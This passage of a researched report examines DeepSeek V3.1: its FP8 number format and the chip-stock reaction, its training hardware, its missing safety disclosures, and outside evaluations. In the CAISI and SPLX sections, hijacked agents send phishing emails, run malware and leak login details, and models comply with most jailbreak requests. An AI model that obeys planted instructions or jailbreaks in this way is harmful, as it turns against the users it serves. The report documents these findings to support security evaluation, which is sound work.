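On Friday 22 August, the day after the release, shares in the chip designer Cambricon rose 20 percent in Shanghai, according to Jiang. In Hong Kong, the chip manufacturers Hua Hong and SMIC rose 18 percent and 10 percent respectively. Geopolitechs reports that SMIC rose 14 percent, probably referring to its mainland shares, that Cambricon reached a record high, and that the chip designer Hygon rose by the daily limit. Cambricon's price had already more than doubled since a low in July, so the comment added to an existing rally.

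Analysts and industry insiders told Jiang that the format showed a new level of coordination between Chinese model developers and chipmakers. Geopolitechs cited a Phoenix News report that nearly all of China's leading chipmakers were in talks with DeepSeek. Trivium China disagreed, writing that markets "appear to have misunderstood" the comment. Its headline describes DeepSeek as nudging chipmakers to support FP8, which would make the comment more a request than news of a breakthrough.

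Trivium's caution fits the technical evidence better. DeepSeek chose a format that new Chinese chips could use, and it may well have discussed this with their makers. But the comment contained nothing about how fast the chips were, how many their makers could produce, or whether DeepSeek had tested them.

Some reports claimed more than DeepSeek had. Goldman wrote that V3.1 was "specifically tuned to perform well on Chinese-made chips", although DeepSeek's comment was about chips not yet on sale. Huawei's main AI chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, had no native support for FP8. To run V3 and R1 on it, Huawei's engineers had to convert the models to 8-bit integers, as they explain in *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025).

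Geopolitechs pointed out that Cambricon and Moore Threads already had chips with FP8 support, but this does not show whether those chips could apply UE8M0 scales. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Hopper chips, for example, accelerate FP8 but lack the circuits for MXFP8.

### What hardware did DeepSeek train V3.1 on?

V3.1 began from the V3 base model, which DeepSeek had trained on H800s. DeepSeek did not disclose what hardware it used for the additional long-text training and the post-training.

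The number format doesn't show which chips DeepSeek used to train V3.1. Mishra and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with MXFP8 on 3,072 Hopper GPUs by simulating the format in software. So DeepSeek could have trained V3.1 with UE8M0 scales on Nvidia chips that have no built-in support for them.

The best evidence about DeepSeek's experience with Chinese chips is a Financial Times report by Eleanor Olcott and Zijing Wu, which Mowshowitz quotes. Chinese authorities encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips after R1 came out in January 2025, according to three people familiar with the matter. DeepSeek then ran into persistent technical problems while training R2, R1's planned successor. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference (running the finished model). One person said the problems were the main reason DeepSeek did not launch the model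 in May as planned.

The report is about R2 and relies on unnamed sources, so it cannot show how DeepSeek trained V3.1, but it makes it less likely that DeepSeek used Huawei chips. Mowshowitz wrote that DeepSeek had to do "a lot of their training this year" on Ascend, but the passage he quotes describes a failed attempt and a return to Nvidia.

### Which Chinese chips gained support later?

Four weeks after the comment, Huawei announced chips that matched it, though DeepSeek never confirmed that it had meant Huawei. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a speech on 18 September, Xu (2025) said the Ascend 950 series would support FP8, MXFP8 and the 4-bit format MXFP4. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* lists neither FP8 nor MXFP8 among the 910C's formats, so support for them was new in the 950 series. Huawei planned to release the 950PR, mainly for processing prompts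 and for recommendation systems, in the first quarter of 2026, and the 950DT, for training and for generating text, in the fourth. It has since launched the 950PR, according to DIGITIMES's *Huawei's Ascend 950PR debuts with nearly 3x H20 performance*.

More Chinese companies were ready when DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. Huawei, Cambricon, Hygon and Moore Threads all adapted their chips to the model on release day, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Ascend, Cambricon and Hygon Completed Day 0 Adaptation to DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Adaptation means that the model runs on a chip, possibly through software conversion, so it does not show that all four companies had built microscaling into their hardware.

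DeepSeek kept UE8M0 only in part. V4-Flash combines MXFP4 experts with UE8M0 scales in its other main layers, according to the documentation for vLLM, an open-source program for running language models. The base version of V4-Flash uses 32-bit scales for those layers.

DeepSeek was more open about hardware in its V4 report, but only on one point. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a method for overlapping calculation with communication between chips in a mixture-of-experts model, which DeepSeek tested on both Nvidia GPUs and Huawei Ascend chips. The method ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives on general inference work. The code DeepSeek released for it uses CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. eHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026) noted that DeepSeek had never before placed the two companies' chips side by side in this way, and called V4 "explicitly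 tuned for domestic chips". The test supports only the narrower claim that one important part of the system works on both companies' chips.

Huawei said its chips did part of the training of V4-Flash, according to a Reuters report cited in The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. DeepSeek did not say whether it also used Nvidia chips. The Shenzhen government announced that a research group including Huawei later post-trained the larger V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. The 910C has no native FP8 support, so the group post-trained the model without hardware support for UE8M0.

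## What do the documents say about safety, and what did outside testers find?

DeepSeek published no safety tests with V3.1. The most thorough outside evaluation came almost six weeks later from CAISI, which found that DeepSeek's models followed malicious instructions far more often than American models did. V3.1 also appears less secure than R1-0528, one of the two models it replaced.

### What the card and release note leave out

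Developers can test a model's safety in several ways before they release it. Refusal tests measure how often the model turns down harmful requests, and red-teaming means attacking the model to find weaknesses. Dangerous-capability tests measure how much it could help someone with tasks such as building a biological weapon or breaking into a network. Agent-security tests measure how easily an outsider can make an agent act against its user's interests.

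Neither DeepSeek's model card nor its English release note contains results of any of these kinds. All 17 benchmarks on the card measure ability. DeepSeek also left out V3.1's intended uses, uses it advised against, and known risks. The lack of agent-security results stands out because DeepSeek promoted V3.1 for agent work. An agent reads web pages, emails and files that strangers may have written, and any of them could contain instructions meant to mislead it.

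NVIDIA supplied some of the missing information on its own page for the model. It suggests uses such as legal document analysis, debugging and agents that call outside systems, and tells developers to check that the model meets their industry's requirements. It lists both the collection method and the labelling method for the training data as "Undisclosed".

OpenAI published far more about the safety of GPT-5, a closed model released the same month. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared what AI companies disclose about dangerous capabilities and found that GPT-5's system card, a long safety report, covers biological risks, hacking, the automation of AI research, and deception. Outside testers did some of the testing. For DeepSeek, the institute entered "Not Mentioned" in all four areas, though it was assessing R1 rather than V3.1.

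OpenAI also published safety tests for gpt-oss, its open-weight model of August 2025. The model card includes refusal and jailbreak tests, and tests of a copy that OpenAI deliberately trained for biological and cyber misuse to see how dangerous the weights could become if malicious users retrained them.

### What DeepSeek published elsewhere

DeepSeek's website has a general statement about how the company trains its models. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a university centre that scores AI developers on how much they disclose, quotes it at length. DeepSeek says it filters hate speech, pornography, violence and spam out of its training data, tries to remove personal information, and uses both software and human reviewers to reduce bias. The quoted passages don't name a particular model or give test results.

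DeepSeek also published safety material on R1 in the supplement to its September 2025 *Nature* paper on that model. The R1 results do not carry over to V3.1, which had different post-training. But one passage from the supplement, quoted by Stanford CRFM, is relevant to V3.1 because it describes the V3 base model from which DeepSeek built both models. DeepSeek trained that base on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic data, although some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The passage covers only the original pretraining, not the long text that DeepSeek added later.

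Stanford CRFM published its scores in December 2025, apparently based on R1. DeepSeek earned four points on the first 15 indicators, which all concern training data. Two were for explaining the source and purpose of its synthetic data, and two were for explaining how and why it filtered its data. It earned no points for disclosure about its web crawler, its licensed sources or data labelers' conditions.

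### CAISI's evaluation

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4). According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it built with universities and other federal agencies. Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran them itself instead of using the company's API.

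CAISI later reprinted some of the capability scores in an evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking. The figures are percentages of tasks solved:

| Test | Area | V3.1 | R1-0528 | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 | gpt-oss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-Bench | Hacking | 36.7 | 36.0 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 |
| Cybench | Hacking | 40.0 | 35.5 | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 54.8 | 44.6 | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 |
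| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 89.0 | 89.0 | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 |
| MMMLU | Knowledge in many languages | 82.2 | 81.9 | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 |
| GPQA | Science | 79.3 | 81.3 | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 86.2 | 87.6 | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 77.6 | 73.3 | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 |

GPT-5 beat V3.1 on all eight tests, by wide margins in hacking and by less than a point on MMLU-Pro. V3.1 beat Claude Opus 4 in science and mathematics, and it beat gpt-oss on everything except hacking.

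CAISI's SWE-bench results confirm that V3.1 was better at repairing software than R1-0528, but by about 10 points rather than the 21 in DeepSeek's figures. DeepSeek reported 66.0 for V3.1, and CAISI measured 54.8. CAISI has since noted that its scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, agent software and token budgets. Yet for R1-0528 CAISI got 44.6, the same as DeepSeek. DeepSeek's internal framework may have suited V3.1 unusually well.

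CAISI also found that, despite V3.1's low token prices, GPT-5-mini performed at a similar level for 35 percent less on average across 13 benchmarks.

#### Agent hijacking

An attacker hijacks an agent by planting instructions in material the agent will read while working for someone else. CAISI tested for this with AgentDojo, a public testing framework, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025). Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details in a simulated environment.

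In CAISI's best-known result, agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions. NIST calls R1-0528 DeepSeek's "most secure model". If that is right, V3.1 was no safer and was probably easier to hijack.

*NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, Daily Security Review's second-hand account of the full report, gives the only separate figure for V3.1. In one set of tests, V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48 percent of hijacking attempts, while the leading American model produced none. The source is weak, but the figure is consistent with NIST's ranking.

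#### Malicious requests

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. NIST again names R1-0528 as DeepSeek's most secure model, so V3.1's rate was presumably at least as high. Ticong gives a range of 95 to 100 percent for DeepSeek without saying which models it covers. NIST's 94 percent falls just outside that range, possibly because the two figures were counted differently.

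#### Censorship

CAISI asked the models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations and checked the answers for misleading Communist Party narratives. Ticong reports that V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models. CAISI ran the weights on its own machines, so the pattern must come from the model's training, not from a filter on DeepSeek's servers.

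V3.1 does seem to have improved on R1-0528 here. In December 2025 CAISI described R1-0528 as the most censored Chinese model it had tested.

V3.1 was getting considerable use by the time CAISI published these results, despite the quiet start Mowshowitz noted. According to Ticong, the model received 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models.

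### Was the evaluation fair?

The US government presented CAISI's work in openly political terms. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described it as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI is part of Lutnick's department, and he had created it in June 2025 from the former US AI Safety Institute. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* quotes Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman who hoped the report would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices.

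Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* gave the fullest criticism of the report, calling it "a political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford makes uncensored AI models and so has a stake in the argument. The essay makes several complaints, some better than others.

Hartford is right that CAISI reported no backdoors or spyware in the weights, and that a model running on a user's own computer sends nothing to China. But NIST's announcement is about how the models respond to attacks, and it does not allege backdoors. A model can be easy to hijack without containing malicious code, and Hartford's list of the report's findings leaves out agent hijacking.

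The complaint about private benchmarks is fair, since outsiders cannot check them, but it does not apply to AgentDojo. Hartford also objects that CAISI tested for Chinese bias but not American bias. V3.1 did repeat more Chinese government narratives than the American models did, but because of this gap the test cannot be used to rank the models on political bias in general.

CAISI included an open model, gpt-oss, among the four American models it compared with DeepSeek's, so Hartford exaggerates in writing that it compared DeepSeek with no other open models. The selection was still narrow, since all four came from OpenAI and Anthropic. A wider set of open-weight models would have shown whether DeepSeek's were unusually weak or typical. The DeepSeek selection was also slightly out of date, because DeepSeek had replaced V3.1 in its API by the time the report came out.

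CAISI later published findings favorable to Chinese models, which makes it hard to dismiss the results as propaganda. In 2026 it found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less than a comparable OpenAI model on five of seven benchmarks. In July of that year it found that no publicly available attack could hijack GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

#### Testing the weights alone

A stronger objection to the comparison is that CAISI tests open-weight models without extra safeguards. A company that runs a model as a service can add filters that check requests and answers, and a downloaded model has none. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI explains that it tests open-weight models this way because that is how they would run if a user hosted them. It warns that tests through DeepSeek's own API might give different results, especially on security.

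In that 2026 assessment, CAISI left the filters on when it tested the safeguards of closed American models. If it did the same in 2025, part of the gap between DeepSeek and the American companies came from the filters rather than the models. The comparison is still useful to a business deciding whether to host V3.1 itself, since V3.1 would come without filters. It is less useful for judging DeepSeek's app or how well each company trained its model to refuse.

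The jailbreak figures also matter less for open weights than they seem to, because anyone with the right skills can remove a downloaded model's refusals altogether. But hijacking harms the person running the agent, who has good reason to keep the model's defences in place.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. They succeeded at least once against every model, but far more often against some than others. This variation supports CAISI's view that hijacking rates are worth comparing, even though no leading model is immune.

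#### A commercial test

The security company SPLX also tested V3.1. Its *Deepseek-V3.1 AI Red Teaming* (2025) gives the model a safety score of 12 percent with no system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model) and 90 percent with a basic one. SPLX sells such testing and a tool that writes stronger prompts, so it gains from a poor first score and a large improvement. Even so, the result suggests that a developer could prevent much of V3.1's harmful output with ordinary instructions. Attacks were harder to stop. V3.1 scored only 41 percent for security with the basic prompt and 73 percent with SPLX's own.

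### Did later versions add safety results?

DeepSeek's change log gives no safety results for any model from Terminus to V4.1-Flash. The September 2026 entry for V4.1-Flash lists 19 benchmark scores, all of which measure ability.

Three of those scores are for cybersecurity tests, including 88.1 on CyberGym. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic used CyberGym to assess the hacking risk of its Claude Sonnet 4.5. DeepSeek presents its cybersecurity scores as achievements and does not discuss the hacking risk.

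Outside testers have continued to evaluate DeepSeek's models. CAISI's first evaluation of V4 Pro, in May 2026, covered only capability and cost, and found the model about eight months behind the leading American ones. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a smaller gap in hacking, where V4 Pro matched a Claude model released five months earlier.

CAISI tested V4's safeguards in July as part of its work on GLM-5.2. It judged GLM-5.2 probably harder to hijack than the other open-weight models, and found that it answered fewer sensitive biological questions than the other Chinese models. V4 was in both comparisons, so its safeguards appear to have been weaker than GLM-5.2's in both respects. American models answered far fewer of the biological questions than any Chinese model.

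DeepSeek added a safety check to its API on 13 November 2026 that developers can turn on. It reviews the model's inputs and outputs and returns a refusal marker when it finds a risk. DeepSeek calls this "basic risk control". The check runs on DeepSeek's servers, so it doesn't cover people who run V3.1 themselves.

### Why did DeepSeek publish no safety tests?

DeepSeek has not explained the omission. It may have seen V3.1 as a minor update that needed no new safety report, and it calls the model an "upgrade" on the model card. However, it considered the changes large enough to rerun 17 capability benchmarks, and it advertised new agent abilities that bring new risks. CAISI's ranking of R1-0528 as the more secure model also shows why an update needs its own tests. DeepSeek also gave no safety results in the change log for V4.1-Flash, even though that model began a new architecture.

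Another possibility is that developers of open-weight models do not usually publish such tests. This is true of some Chinese companies. CAISI notes that Z.ai reported no results for agent security or safeguards with GLM-5.2, and the Future of Life Institute found almost nothing from Z.ai or Alibaba on dangerous capabilities. In the United States, by contrast, OpenAI published tests for gpt-oss, and Meta mentioned testing its open-weight Llama 4 for weapons and hacking risks, though it gave few details.

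Chinese rules may also play a part. When DeepSeek introduced its safety check, it reminded developers who serve the public of duties such as reviewing content, registering large models and labelling AI output. These duties concern running a service. As DeepSeek describes them, none requires publishing test results, so a Chinese company could meet them all and still release a model card like V3.1's. But DeepSeek published safety material on R1 a month later, so the rules explain at most why it didn't have to do the same for V3.1.

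The explanation with the best evidence for DeepSeek's silence on safety is that it is customary among Chinese developers. The explanation with the least evidence is that V3.1 was a minor update, because DeepSeek stayed silent through much larger releases.
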